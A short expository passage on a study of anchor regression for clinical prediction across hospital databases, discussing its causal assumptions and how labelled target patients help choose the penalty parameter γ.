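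The study is better evidence for the value of target data than for the causal theory behind anchor regression. The theory requires that nothing in the model influences the variable that marks differences between patients, such as the database they come from. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so other variables in the model could influence them, but the penalty still improved some predictions when the researchers used these codes as the marker. The method is therefore more widely usable, but its success does not confirm the causal assumptions.

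Labelled target patients also helped with choosing γ, which the theory leaves to the analyst. The right value depends on how much the target will differ from the sources. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one source database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. With labelled target patients, they could choose γ by testing on those patients, without having to guess the size of the shift.
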